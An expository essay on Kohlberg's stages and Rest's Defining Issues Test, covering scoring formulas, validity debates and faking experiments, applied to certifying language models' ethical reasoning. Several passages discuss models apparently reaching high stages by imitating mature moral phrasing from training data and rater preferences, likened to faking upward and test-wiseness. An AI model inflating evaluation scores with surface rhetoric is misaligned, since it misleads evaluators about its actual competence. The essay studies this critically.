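# What moral development tests teach about certifying the ethical reasoning of AI

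## Moral-judgment tests and how they are scored

A moral-judgment test scores how a respondent reasons about moral dilemmas, not which option the respondent chooses. The best-known tests descend from the work of two American psychologists, Lawrence Kohlberg and James Rest. Kohlberg began interviewing boys in Chicago about such dilemmas in the 1950s, and Rest turned Kohlberg's interview into a multiple-choice questionnaire in the 1970s. Researchers have since used the tests on schoolchildren, university students and trainees in professions such as dentistry, and more recently have given the same dilemmas to large language models. Anyone who must approve a model for work with moral stakes therefore needs to know what an evaluator may certify on the basis of a high score. To certify a system here means to state, based on tests, that it reasons well enough about ethics for a stated use.

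In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models six classic moral dilemmas and had another language model sort more than 600 answers into Kohlberg's six stages. The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the answers, compared with about 20% of people in the paper's reference figures. Even the lowest-scoring model averaged Stage 5. An evaluator who relied on these scores alone would certify every model in the study. Kasat and colleagues suspect that the models have learned the phrasing of mature moral argument without the development that normally lies behind it, which they call "moral ventriloquism."

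Philosophers distinguish moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, explains the distinction in its account of a *Nature* paper by the philosopher Joshua May and researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities. A test of performance alone is vulnerable to what Haas and colleagues, as cited in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), call the facsimile problem, in which a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without stable underlying commitments. A certificate of ethical reasoning is a claim about competence. At first sight, the tests of Kohlberg and Rest seem well suited to supporting such a claim, because both men wanted to examine the reasons behind a respondent's choice.

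### Kohlberg's stages and the interview

Kohlberg started from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's finding that children's moral thinking changes between the ages of about 10 and 12. He thought the changes might continue through adolescence, and his core sample was 72 boys aged 10, 13 and 16. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) gives the text of his most famous dilemma. A woman is dying of cancer. A druggist in her town has discovered a drug that might save her, but he charges $2,000 for a small dose, ten times what it costs him to make. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only about half the price. The druggist refuses to lower the price or wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks into the store and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should have done that.

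Kohlberg sorted the answers into three levels, each with two stages. At the preconventional level, people do not yet reason as members of a society. In Stage 1, an act is wrong because authorities forbid and punish it. In Stage 2, an act is right if it serves the person's own interests, including through fair exchanges of favours. Two typical preconventional arguments are that Heinz should steal the drug because his wife might return the favour some day, and that he should not because he could get more years in prison than he could stand.

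At the conventional level, people reason from the expectations of their family, community or country. Stage 3 respondents care about good motives and close relationships, and many say that no husband should sit and watch his wife die. Stage 4 respondents take the point of view of society as a whole. They may sympathise with Heinz but still condemn the theft, arguing that there would be chaos if everyone broke the law whenever they felt they had a good reason.

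At the postconventional level, the highest, people use principles to judge laws and customs themselves. Stage 5 respondents treat law as a social contract that people should normally keep and should change by democratic means, but they hold that some rights, such as the right to life, come before any particular law. One young man told Kohlberg that life matters more than property, that Heinz ought to save even a stranger, and that a judge should punish Heinz lightly. Stage 6 respondents look for a solution that would be just from everyone's point of view. Crain illustrates this with the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls, in which even the druggist would put the dying woman's life above his property if he did not know which of the two he would be.

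A respondent's stage depends on the reasons they give, not on their verdict on Heinz. A child can approve of the theft and still be at Stage 1, for instance by arguing that Heinz will not get punished because he asked first and took nothing big. People at different stages can also use the same words. Crain points out that people at Stage 4 often speak of a "right to life", but for them the right holds because their religion or social group upholds it, while people at Stage 5 try to work out what any society ought to value. To tell these stages apart, a rater needs to know why the respondent thinks the right holds.

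In the Moral Judgment Interview, people explain their answers to dilemmas and trained raters assign a stage. The interviewer asks follow-up questions, such as whether Heinz had a right to steal the drug, whether he violated the druggist's rights, and what sentence the judge should give him. Anne Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues published the full scoring manual as *The measurement of moral judgment* (1987), with three equivalent forms of the interview. Raters follow four steps that remove the subject matter of an answer and leave only the abstract structure of its argument. Kasat and colleagues had a judge model classify written answers as they stood, without follow-up questions.

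By the time of the manual, raters no longer scored Stage 6. According to Crain, researchers were not finding people who consistently reasoned at that stage, and Kohlberg had concluded that his dilemmas could not separate it from Stage 5, so raters scored all postconventional answers as Stage 5. It therefore seems odd that the judge model in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* placed 31% of the models' answers in Stage 6. Prompting a model to classify answers by Kohlberg's framework is much looser than having a trained rater use the manual, so the comparison with human percentages is rough.

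### The Defining Issues Test

Rest and his colleagues at the University of Minnesota came to doubt the interview method. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) argue that people can report the products of their thinking but have poor access to the mental operations that produced them. They note that Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like Rawls, while those of Carol Gilligan, a psychologist who criticised Kohlberg's theory as biased against women, sounded like feminists. A third team's interviewees said they did not deliberate about their moral actions at all. Interviews also require people to produce an argument, which is harder than recognising one, just as recalling an old telephone number is harder than picking it out of a list of five. Rest and his colleagues think this is one reason interviews so rarely find postconventional reasoning in any country.

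The Defining Issues Test (DIT), first published in 1974, is Rest's alternative to Kohlberg's interview. Respondents rate and rank ready-made considerations instead of explaining themselves. According to Thoma (2023), a long-time DIT researcher, the original stories all came from Kohlberg's work, and the items were distilled from what people had said in his interviews. Kohlberg was supportive but teased Rest's group that getting a developmental score from ratings and rankings looked like alchemy. The original version, DIT-1, has six dilemmas, including Heinz. DIT-2, a 1999 revision, has five.

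*DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) includes a complete dilemma from the revised test. Mustaq Singh's family is close to starving during a famine in northern India, and he thinks about stealing food from a rich man who is hoarding it. Respondents first mark how strongly they favour taking the food. They then read twelve short items, most of them a single question. One reads "Shouldn't the community's laws be upheld?" Others concern whether a loving father would naturally steal for his family, or whether laws are getting in the way of a basic claim that every member of society has. Respondents rate each item from 1 (great importance) to 5 (no importance), then rank the four most important.

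Each item deliberately gives only enough of an argument for a person who already thinks that way to recognise it and fill in the rest. In theory, someone who does not think that way will find the item unconvincing or unclear and pass over it. The method depends on the assumption that people rank highly the items whose reasoning they understand and use.

The P score is the percentage of a respondent's ranking points that go to postconventional items. An item ranked first carries 4 points, second 3, third 2 and fourth 1, so each dilemma has 10 points to give and the six dilemmas of DIT-1 have 60. If postconventional items take first and third place in the Heinz dilemma, the respondent earns 4 + 2 = 6 of its 10 points. An invented respondent might finish the test like this:

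| DIT-1 dilemma | Places taken by postconventional items | Points out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Heinz and the drug | first, third | 6 |
| Escaped prisoner | second | 3 |
| Student newspaper | none | 0 |
| Doctor and dying patient | first, second | 7 |
| Hiring a minority worker | first, fourth | 5 |
| Student protest | first | 4 |
| Total | | 25 out of 60 |

The P score is 100 × 25/60, or about 42. In a sample that Rest and colleagues tested for the DIT-2 study, the mean P score on DIT-1 was 23 for ninth-graders, 34 for college seniors and 54 for graduate and professional students, so this respondent would fall between the last two groups. The highest possible score is 95, because some dilemmas have fewer than four postconventional items. The calculation does not use the respondent's verdicts on the six cases or the ratings.

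Leaving out the ratings troubled the test's developers, since it meant throwing away most of what respondents had told them. Rest, Thoma and colleagues (1997), in *Alchemy and Beyond*, tried dozens of other formulas, most of which did worse than P, before they settled on the N2 score. It adds a second component to P: how far a respondent rates the least advanced items below the most advanced ones. In words, a scorer takes the average rating of the Stage 5 and 6 items, subtracts the average rating of the Stage 2 and 3 items, and divides the difference by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of that respondent's ratings across all these items. The scorer then multiplies the result by three and adds it to P. In symbols:

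N2 before rescaling = P + 3 × (M₅₆ − M₂₃) / SD

Here M₅₆ and M₂₃ are the two average ratings and SD is the standard deviation. Larger numbers must mean greater importance, so ratings from a sheet on which 1 means "great" must be reversed before subtracting. If the averages are then 4.0 and 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1.2, the weighted component is 3 × (4.0 − 2.5) / 1.2 = 3.75. The weight is three because the unweighted component varied about a third as much as P. A final step rescales the scores so that N2 has the same mean and standard deviation as P in a reference sample of 1,115 people.

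Two respondents who rank principled items equally high get the same P score, but if one of them also rates appeals to self-interest as highly important, that person's N2 score will be lower. Rest and colleagues took the idea partly from the German psychologist Georg Lind, whose test uses ratings alone, and partly from a course for dental students, who after teaching preferred more advanced items and rejected simplistic ones more firmly. Across four studies of ethics teaching, with 502 participants in all, N2 showed the change from before to after more strongly than P did. Rest and colleagues chose N2 from dozens of formulas by comparing them on familiar data sets, which risks overstating its advantage. The DIT-2 study eases that worry somewhat, since N2 again gave stronger results than P with 200 new participants.

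### From stages to schemas

As results from the DIT accumulated, Rest's group also moved away from Kohlberg's picture of a staircase on which each person stands on one step. They had found that people use several kinds of reasoning at once and that development shows up as a gradual shift in the mix. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*, therefore speak of schemas, general knowledge structures in long-term memory that people use to interpret new situations. They describe three:

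- The personal interest schema covers Stages 2 and 3. A person weighs what each individual in the story stands to gain or lose, including those to whom the actor has ties of affection. The two stages merge because DIT answers did not separate them statistically.
- The maintaining norms schema corresponds to Stage 4. Society needs clear rules that apply to everyone, and people should obey laws and authorities because the social order depends on it.
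- The postconventional schema covers Stages 5 and 6. Moral obligations rest on ideals that people can share, that bind everyone reciprocally, and that stay open to criticism.

Each schema's score is the share of ranking points given to its items, and the postconventional score is the same as the P score. Researchers also use this scoring to test language models. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024), for example, applies it to a multilingual version of the DIT.

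The change also made the scale less dependent on Rawls. Kohlberg had modelled Stage 6 on his work, and critics objected that this built a contested theory of justice into a psychological scale. Under the newer definition, a libertarian, a communitarian and a follower of Rawls can all count as postconventional. Some positions still fall outside it, including religious views in which God's will is beyond scrutiny and the theory that moral statements only express approval or disapproval. Rest and colleagues openly make the value judgment that postconventional thinking is ethically more advanced, as well as later in development. An evaluator who certifies a system because of a high P score adopts that judgment too, and would owe an explanation to people who do not share it.

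### Reliability, validity and inflated scores

Reliability is how consistent a test's results are when nothing relevant has changed. For the interview, the main concern is whether two raters assign the same stage to the same answers. For a questionnaire, researchers check whether its parts give consistent results and whether people score about the same when they retake it. Researchers usually measure consistency among the parts with Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1. The DIT's alpha is in the upper .70s or low .80s, and its retest figures are similar. Rest and colleagues reasonably call these values adequate.

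A test can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports treating a score as a measure of the trait it is named after, and no single study can establish it. Rest and colleagues set out seven criteria for a test of moral judgment: scores should differ between groups of different age and education, rise over time in the same people, correlate with measures of moral comprehension, respond to ethics teaching, relate to behaviour and professional decisions, predict political attitudes, and be reliable. Several of these criteria assume that the test-taker has lived a human life. A language model does not go through school, so evidence that P scores rise from ninth grade to graduate school does not by itself show what the same score means for a model.

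Reliability can also mean something different for models than for people. Kasat and colleagues found that each model's stage scores were almost identical from one dilemma to the next, with a consistency coefficient above .90. They treat this as a warning sign because human respondents shift between stages as the dilemma changes, although a coefficient that high would normally count in favour of a questionnaire for people.

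Two further terms describe ways of getting a score that is too high. Faking upward means changing one's ordinary answers to get a higher score. A job applicant who privately thinks Heinz should worry about prison, but who ranks the items about rights first because they sound impressive, is faking upward. Test-wiseness is skill at using a test's format, wording or known scoring to gain marks without having the trait being measured. A respondent who has read how the P score works can raise it by spotting the items about principles and ranking them highest. Test-wiseness does not require the respondent to depart from an ordinary answer or intend to deceive, since it can be a habit picked up through practice.

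Rest's group anticipated some of this. Each story contains items that sound lofty but mean nothing. According to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT*, these items serve to detect people trying to fake a high score. In the famine story, "Is the epitome of eating reconcilable with the culpability of stealing?" fits that description. Such an item can catch someone who chooses items by how they sound, but it is less likely to catch someone who has seen it before.

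### How language models are trained

Developers build a language model in two broad phases, and both can affect its scores on these tests. In the first, they train it to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. That text is likely to include the Heinz dilemma many times over, with textbook tables of sample answers for every stage. May notes more generally that today's models have already learned the moral tests that experts wrote for humans and the published commentary on the answers. In the second phase, people or other AI systems rate the model's answers, and the developers adjust the model to make highly rated kinds of answers more likely. Kasat and colleagues argue that raters tend to reward appeals to human rights and universal principles, so a model learns to produce Stage 5 and 6 language whenever a moral dilemma appears. The first phase could teach a model how to answer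 the tests before anyone evaluates it, and the second could raise its score much as a wish to impress raises a job applicant's.

It is uncertain how much of the 86% comes from the ratings. Kasat and colleagues did not examine any developer's rating data; they infer the incentive from published descriptions of the method. When they compared models by type of training, the effect on stage was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). That was a weak test because it compared general-purpose models with models tuned for coding or step-by-step reasoning, and included no group that had learned from text alone. Their explanation is plausible, and it fits the finding that prompts made little difference to the stage of the answers. But a model that had learned to reason from principles would also score high under every prompt, so the scores alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

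## Correlational studies of what the tests measure

Long before anyone gave the Heinz dilemma to a language model, critics of the DIT suggested that high scorers might simply be good with words, politically liberal, or raised in a culture that shares Kohlberg's ideals. Psychologists have tested these explanations mainly through correlational studies, in which many people take the DIT and other measures, and researchers check which scores rise and fall together. A correlation runs from −1 to 1. Its square gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, so a correlation of .60 corresponds to 36%.

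### The seven criteria

Rest and colleagues use the combined results of more than 400 published articles to argue that the DIT meets their seven criteria.

| Criterion | Main evidence for DIT-1 |
|---|---|
| Differences between age and education groups | Education accounts for 30 to 50% of the variation in scores in mixed samples |
| Gains over time in the same people | Effect size of 0.80 from first to final year of college (a dozen studies, 755 students) |
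| Links with moral comprehension | Correlations in the .60s |
| Response to ethics teaching | Effect size of 0.41 for courses that discuss dilemmas, against 0.09 in comparison groups (over 50 studies) |
| Links with behaviour and professional decisions | 32 of 47 measures statistically significant |
| Links with political attitudes | Correlations mostly between .40 and .60 |
| Reliability | Cronbach's alpha in the upper .70s or low .80s |

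An effect size here is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed and the effect size is 0.80, the average final-year student would outscore about 79% of first-year students. Few things researchers have measured in college students change as much.

The DIT-2 study also examined education, in 200 participants ranging from ninth-graders to graduate students (mostly in dentistry). Education level correlated .62 with P scores on DIT-1 and .69 with N2 scores on DIT-2. It therefore accounted for 38% and 48% of the variance, within the range from the larger samples. Age correlated less strongly with the same scores, at .52 and .56.

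A worthless test would be unlikely to produce this record, but several of the results would also appear if the DIT measured some other ability that grows with schooling. Graduate students read dense sentences more easily than ninth-graders do, and final-year students have had more practice at finding the most abstract consideration in a list. Part of the gain from teaching could also be test-wiseness, because a course that consists of discussing dilemmas makes students rehearse the kind of argument that scores well on the test.

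One exception to the upward trend helps the DIT's defenders. *Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education* (2011) found that medical students' DIT-2 scores fell. Medical students do not lose vocabulary as they train, so their scores should not fall if the test measured only schooling or verbal skill. However, boredom with the questionnaire could also lower scores without any change in moral judgment.

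### Verbal ability

The most direct challenge came from Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal Ability?* They asked whether the DIT has incremental validity, meaning whether it adds information beyond existing measures of verbal ability and general intelligence. They ran two independent studies of intellectually precocious adolescents, from the top 0.5% in ability. The sample was well chosen because age, schooling and verbal skill rise together in most samples, whereas these adolescents had the verbal skill of much older people without the years of experience.

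The gifted adolescents scored higher on the DIT than both peers of average ability and college freshmen who were four or five years older. Verbal ability appeared to account for this advantage, whereas the other psychological variables that Sanders and colleagues examined did not. They concluded that their data did not confirm the hypothesis that the DIT is distinct from ordinary measures of verbal ability. They advised anyone studying moral reasoning to measure verbal ability as well.

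Failing to confirm that the test measures something distinct from verbal ability doesn't show that the two are the same, and results from the top 0.5% may not hold for everyone else. Verbal ability could also improve moral judgment. People meet most moral arguments in words, so someone who follows complicated arguments easily may come to understand rights and duties sooner. If so, the gifted adolescents' scores correctly reflected better moral judgment, which they had developed because of their verbal ability. The correlations can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the test just measures verbal ability.

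Rest's group replied with a review of more than 20 studies by Thoma and others. Rest and colleagues summarise it as showing that DIT scores predict the outcomes in the seven criteria beyond what verbal ability or general intelligence predicts. They add that no other single variable explains the whole set of findings as well as moral judgment does. The second argument has some force, since nobody would expect an ethics course to change scores on a vocabulary test. It would be stronger if the group had followed the advice from Sanders and colleagues in its next validation study, of the DIT-2. The 200 participants in that study answered questions about politics and religion but took no test of verbal ability.

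Members of the group later returned to the question. A 2009 paper by Thoma, Derryberry and Narvaez, listed among the University of Notre Dame's *Moral and Political Judgment* publications, uses social and political outcomes to address whether the DIT measures something distinct from verbal ability. Those outcomes are a reasonable place to look for something a vocabulary test would miss, but using them makes the defence depend on the DIT's link with politics, which other critics explain differently.

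### Political attitude

People with high P scores tend to be liberals. In *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies*, Narvaez, Getz and colleagues (1999) count 37 statistically significant associations between the DIT and liberal attitudes. The psychologists Emler, Resnick and Malone had argued in 1983 that moral reasoning and political attitudes are "by and large one and the same thing." In their view, adults who choose principled items over law-and-order items differ from other adults in ideology rather than maturity. An experiment in which people answered the DIT in a political role supported this view.

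Rest's group accepts that postconventional thinking correlates with liberal politics but considers them distinct, like height and weight. They argue that a person who moves from the maintaining norms schema to the postconventional one stops supporting authorities unquestioningly and starts holding them to account, and that liberal positions usually suit this attitude better. They also point out that the left and the right each have crude and sophisticated forms, and that a postconventional thinker can criticise injustices on either side.

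Narvaez and colleagues tested the claim in two churches of about 300 members each in the same neighbourhood of Minneapolis–St Paul. One was a United Church of Christ congregation with a liberal reputation and the other an American Baptist congregation with a conservative one. They mailed questionnaires to 100 randomly chosen members of each. The questionnaires included the DIT, a scale of literal Christian belief, one question asking people to rate themselves from liberal (1) to conservative (5), and 40 statements about civil liberties, such as banning books by people involved in "un-American activities." Of the 167 members who replied, they kept the 96 who gave complete and consistent answers. The best weighted combination of moral judgment, religion and politics correlated .79 with views on civil liberties. The same formula predicted these views almost as well in a second, secular sample.

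A strong combination does not by itself show that the DIT adds anything. For that, researchers use a partial correlation: they remove from both measures whatever a third variable can predict, then correlate what is left. With one control variable z, the formula is

r(xy, controlling for z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

Suppose that a moral-judgment test correlates .50 with views on rights and .70 with schooling, and that views on rights correlate .50 with schooling. The partial correlation between the test and views on rights, controlling for schooling, is then (.50 − .35) / √(.51 × .75), or about .24. Schooling would account for roughly half of the original correlation.

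The DIT-2 study reports the real figures. The row for education comes from slightly different samples, because of how many questionnaires passed screening.

| Correlation with views on civil liberties | DIT-1 | DIT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls (P for DIT-1, N2 for DIT-2) | .48 | .50 |
| Controlling for politics and religion (P for DIT-1, N2 for DIT-2) | .40 | .51 |
| Controlling for education | .30 | .28 |

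When Rest and colleagues rescored DIT-1 with N2 and the newer screening rules, its correlation reached .52, so the new dilemmas do not explain the difference between .40 and .51. Controlling for politics and religion lowers the correlation for DIT-1 slightly and leaves the one for DIT-2 unchanged. If moral judgment were simply political identity, controlling for political identity should have brought these correlations close to zero. The strongest version of the claim by Emler, Resnick and Malone therefore fails.

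The partial correlation of .51 may still partly reflect a liberal outlook, because the only control for politics was one five-point question, which can capture only part of anyone's political outlook. The outcome measure, a civil-liberties questionnaire, was itself political, since its designer chose the 30 controversial items because they best separated a group known for backing civil liberties from a group known for backing them selectively. Narvaez and colleagues decided against measuring politics through opinions on policy because such a measure would be too similar to this questionnaire.

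Education is a bigger problem for the DIT than politics is. Controlling for education lowers the correlation from about .50 to about .30, which suggests that education accounts for a good part of the DIT's predictions, though not all of them. Rest and colleagues nevertheless say there is no indication that education can account for these predictions. They controlled for education separately from politics and religion, so it is unclear how much of the link would remain after controlling for all three, or for verbal ability too.

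### Gender, culture and what the test leaves out

Gilligan objected that Kohlberg's scheme treats a typically male concern with justice as the mark of maturity and ranks care for particular people below it. If the DIT put women at a disadvantage, they should score lower than men. Rest and colleagues cite an analysis in which sex explained less than 0.5% of the variation in scores, while education was 250 times as powerful a predictor. This refutes the claim that the DIT puts women at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show that the test gives proper weight to care, since men and women could score equally on a test that neglects it.

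The group more or less concedes that point. It distinguishes macromorality, which concerns the laws, institutions and roles through which strangers cooperate, from micromorality, which concerns how people treat those they deal with face to face. Macromorality emphasizes impartiality and acting on principle, while micromorality emphasizes loyalty and devoted care. Rest and colleagues think Kohlberg's approach is much more useful for macromorality. A certificate based on a high P score might therefore be relevant to a model that advises on public policy, but it would reveal little about a model that people consult about a dying parent or a quarrel with a friend.

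The anthropologist Richard Shweder and others made the corresponding complaint about culture, that Kohlberg had treated the ideals of Western liberalism as the end point of human development. Kohlberg had claimed that almost everyone, in every culture, goes through the same stages in the same order, though some people move faster or get further than others. He wanted a universal morality as a defence against relativism, which he feared would let a Nazi officer excuse himself by pointing to the norms of his group. Rest's group gave up the claim of universality and treats similarity between cultures as a question for research. It allows that communities may arrive at different moralities, provided that their members can debate and criticise them.

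The DIT-2 study's correlations describe how moral judgment, schooling and politics were related among American students in the late 1990s. Of the participants, 98% were US citizens, 97% had English as their first language and 90% called themselves Christian. In another country, support for free speech or for the rights of the accused might be associated with different religious and political views, and P scores could have different correlates.

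### Whether the stages come in order

The studies discussed so far relate a person's total score to something outside the test. Researchers have also examined whether the stages within the test line up in the order the theory predicts. Choi, Han and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Validity study using factor analyses on the Defining Issues Test-2* that very few studies had directly tested the DIT's internal structure.

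The largest such analysis is *Stages of moral judgment development*, which applies item response theory to 55,319 completed DITs. Item response theory places people and test items on one scale. For a test with right and wrong answers, the simplest version gives a person at position θ a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)) of passing an item of difficulty b. The probability is 50% when θ equals b and rises as the person moves up the scale. On the DIT, difficulty instead means how far along the scale a person must be before preferring items of a given stage. If Kohlberg's order is right, Stage 5 items should be harder than Stage 4 items, and Stage 4 items harder than Stage 3 items.

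The order of the stages in the data fitted the theoretical order well, and the results were compatible with a single underlying dimension. But the same stage was harder in some stories than in others. A respondent can therefore look more advanced on one dilemma than on another without any change in reasoning, so anyone who writes new dilemmas for the test needs to check their difficulty.

However, Epstein and others found "no clear evidence of specific stage ordering" when they tested 234 people in three age groups of 78. They followed a 1978 procedure by Davison, Robbins and Swanson but used a more representative group of adults. A sample of 55,319 deserves more weight than one of 234, particularly when the effect may be too small to see in a few dozen people. But a large sample can still be unrepresentative, and the study that failed to replicate the ordering had tried to find more typical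 adults.

Using a pool of more than 40,000 questionnaires, Rest and colleagues sorted respondents by which of the three schemas was dominant and how strongly it dominated. The resulting types correlated in the .50s with education and in the .40s with age. They report that people with one clearly dominant schema handled the dilemmas more easily than people in transition between schemas. Their measures of ease included how rarely a person answered "can't decide" and how little the N2 score varied between dilemmas. In people, steady scores can therefore be a sign of a settled outlook. Kasat and colleagues are suspicious of models whose stage scores barely change between dilemmas, but an evaluator who shares that suspicion needs other evidence that the model is imitating such an outlook.

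All these results concern the order of the stages, which does not establish what the scale measures. If higher-stage items were simply harder to understand, they would also line up along one dimension, which would be verbal ability. Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001), in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students to sort statements typical of the different stages by their moral sophistication. The students' rankings confirmed the predicted order. This supports the theory, since people in two countries recognised the hierarchy. But it also suggests that many respondents can tell which items count as advanced, which would be a problem for a test that relies on people to choose the items they actually reason with.

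### The dispute over explanations

People can easily recognise an advanced item, which may be a reason to return to Kohlberg's method of making them explain their reasoning. Kohlberg called interview scoring "relatively error-free" and considered it the most valid method in theory. Rest's group answered with experiments in which people could not explain their own choices. In one, psychologists flashed drawings of irregular polygons too briefly for participants to notice them. The participants later preferred those polygons to new ones, without knowing why. Rest's group also pointed to experts who cannot describe how they solve problems, and to three-year-olds who speak grammatically but could not state a rule of grammar.

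Rest and colleagues suggest that when interviewers ask people for their reasons, people tend to repeat what they have understood psychologists to be saying. If the psychologist then quotes the answers that fit the theory, the evidence is circular. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development, which now houses the test, still rejects the view that interviews clearly reveal how people think about moral questions.

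The argument succeeds against Kohlberg's claim that interviews have a privileged status, but it is weaker as a case for ratings and rankings. People choose among polygons in a moment and without reasons, whereas they can deliberate about the Heinz dilemma for as long as they like, so findings about the first task may not apply to the second. And if people absorb theories and repeat them in interviews, they can also recognise those theories in a list. A student who has read Rawls can rank a Rawlsian item first as easily as talk like Rawls. Rest's group assumes that the schemas people use on the test also guide their decisions elsewhere, but that assumption needs outside evidence, whether the test uses ratings and rankings or interviews.

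The worry that test-takers repeat theories they have absorbed is much more serious for language models, because their training text probably includes sample answers for every stage. Switching from written explanations to multiple choice does not solve the problem, since a model can draw on the same text for both kinds of answer.

### Populations in which age, schooling and verbal skill come apart

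A test's correlation with moral judgment depends on the population as well as the test. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a test measures only verbal skill, and that verbal skill correlates .70 with moral judgment among people. The test will then also correlate .70 with moral judgment, and will pass many checks of its validity. Among respondents whose verbal skill has no connection with their moral judgment, the same test will have a correlation of zero.

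Gifted adolescents are a mild example of such a population. Lee and Olszewski-Kubilius tested more than 200 gifted high school students and found that their moral judgment scores were comparable to those of people with master's or professional degrees. These teenagers may have reasoned about justice like people ten years older, or the score, which tracks moral growth reasonably well in ordinary samples, may have overstated it in people with exceptional verbal skill. The norms for the general population can't show which explanation is right, because they come from people in whom age, schooling and verbal skill mostly rise together.

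Language models are a far more extreme case, because they acquire enormous verbal skill from text without having to keep a promise or live under a law. The human data do not show how much of a P score would remain if verbal skill were that high and the rest of a human upbringing were missing. Repeating the correlational studies on current models would not help much either, because measuring a correlation requires scores that vary, and the 13 models that Kasat and colleagues tested all averaged Stage 5 or above.

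Even among people, the DIT is much less useful near the top of its scale. A 2023 systematic review, *To kill or not to kill*, calls it a candidate for the gold standard in measuring moral decision-making. But the review warns that a developmental scale may not separate morally mature people who disagree, such as utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences for everyone, and deontologists, who hold that some duties bind whatever the consequences. To repeat the work of Rest's group on models, an evaluator would need systems with widely different scores and an independent measure of their moral judgment, such as their behavior outside questionnaires.

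## Experiments in which people tried to raise their scores

If people can recognise advanced moral arguments, as the students in the sorting study by Boom and colleagues did, they should be able to raise their DIT scores when they have a reason to. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s by changing the instructions they give people before the test. People could usually lower their scores, but those asked for the best or most mature answers usually could not raise them. Scores did rise when psychologists asked people to answer as a philosopher or a political radical.

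### Asking for the best answers

*The influence of political ideology on DIT scores* (Bernardi, Bean and Massey, 2004) describes an early experiment by McGeorge (1975) in which three groups took the DIT twice. Each group took it once under the ordinary instructions. The other time, one group tried to "fake good", another tried to "fake bad", and a control group followed the ordinary instructions again. Those who faked bad scored significantly lower, whether they faked before or after their ordinary attempt. No other difference was significant.

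A 1979 experiment with the Ethical Reasoning Inventory, another objective measure of moral reasoning, produced the same pattern. The experimenters gave 174 college students standard instructions or told them to fake good or bad. The students could not raise their scores, but they could lower them significantly. Those who had first scored high faked lower scores than those who had first scored low, possibly because they understood the lower stages better. Scores under standard instructions were fairly stable over a week (a retest correlation of .80), so the test was probably not too erratic to register an improvement.

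In *Moral Development and the Ability to Fake in a Moral Judgment Test* (1990), Hau gave the DIT to Chinese junior high school students. Some pretended to be someone with high principles of justice, and others someone with low principles. Hau found that the students could not fake high scores, and took this as support for Kohlberg's view that the score reflects what people can understand, not just what they prefer.

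On that view, people should be able to fake bad but not fake good. They have already passed through the lower stages, so they can recognise arguments from those stages as less adequate and pick them on purpose. They cannot yet see why the arguments above their own stage are better, so they don't know what to pick when they try to score high. Rest read McGeorge's results this way, and Bernardi and colleagues even call the DIT "immune to artificial score inflation."

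But people may have failed to improve because they were already doing their best. An honest person ranks the best considerations first under the ordinary instructions, so asking for the best answers changes nothing. People do answer differently when asked for bad answers, since few choose those unprompted. The same results would then appear even if everyone understood every item on the test.

People may also disagree about which answers are best. *Sociopolitical Orientation and Self-Presentation in the Measurement of Moral Judgement* (Kunka, 1985), a doctoral dissertation at Loyola University of Chicago, describes an experiment by Meehan, Woll and Abbott (1979) that used Robert Hogan's Survey of Ethical Attitudes, a test on which political conservatives tend to score high and liberals low. When people were asked only to present themselves favourably, 12 raised their scores, 8 lowered them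 and 5 stayed the same. When they were asked to imagine applying for a job with a conservative or a liberal organisation, their scores moved consistently in the expected direction. An experimenter who looked only at the average under the first instruction might have concluded that people could not fake the test, even though most of them had changed their answers. McGeorge's group averages could also conceal increases and decreases that offset each other.

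These explanations predict different results. If people cannot recognise reasoning above their own level, they should fail to raise their scores whatever the experimenter tells them. If they were already giving the answers they thought best, they might succeed when asked to apply another person's standard.

### Answering as someone else

Yussen (1976) asked people to complete the DIT as they imagined an "average philosopher" would, and their postconventional scores rose. Rest thought they had merely matched the abstract wording of the postconventional items to the way they expected a philosopher to talk. He suggested that a closer analysis would have shown that they also chose more of the meaningless items, which would have made their tests invalid.

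Emler, Renwick and Malone (1983) instead asked people who described themselves as left-wing, moderate or right-wing to take the DIT twice. They answered once from their own point of view and once as either an extreme conservative or a radical. When they answered as themselves, left-wing participants had the highest postconventional scores and right-wing participants the highest Stage 4 scores. When they answered as radicals, all three groups raised their postconventional scores to a common level. When they answered as conservatives, all three groups lowered those scores to another common level, and their Stage 4 scores rose.

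This is hard to reconcile with the idea that conservatives score low because they can't reason postconventionally. Emler and his colleagues also offered an explanation for McGeorge's results. If postconventional items express liberal values, a conservative who wants to give the best answers has no reason to choose them, but will readily do so when asked to answer as a radical.

In *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning* (1989), Markoulis tested this interpretation in a different political culture. Seventy-five politically active students and graduates completed a measure of moral reasoning from their own perspective and from a contrasting one. Markoulis took the results to support Emler's group, though politically active people probably know their opponents' arguments better than most.

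Hau's students were also playing a role, but they did not raise their scores. This may be partly because they were younger than the participants in the other experiments. Some roles may also be easier to imitate than others. Most adults have heard radicals and can imagine how philosophers talk, but "someone with high principles of justice" brings no particular vocabulary to mind. Role-players may therefore succeed when they have a familiar style to copy. This third explanation of the results is compatible with Rest's view that role-players do not understand what they are choosing.

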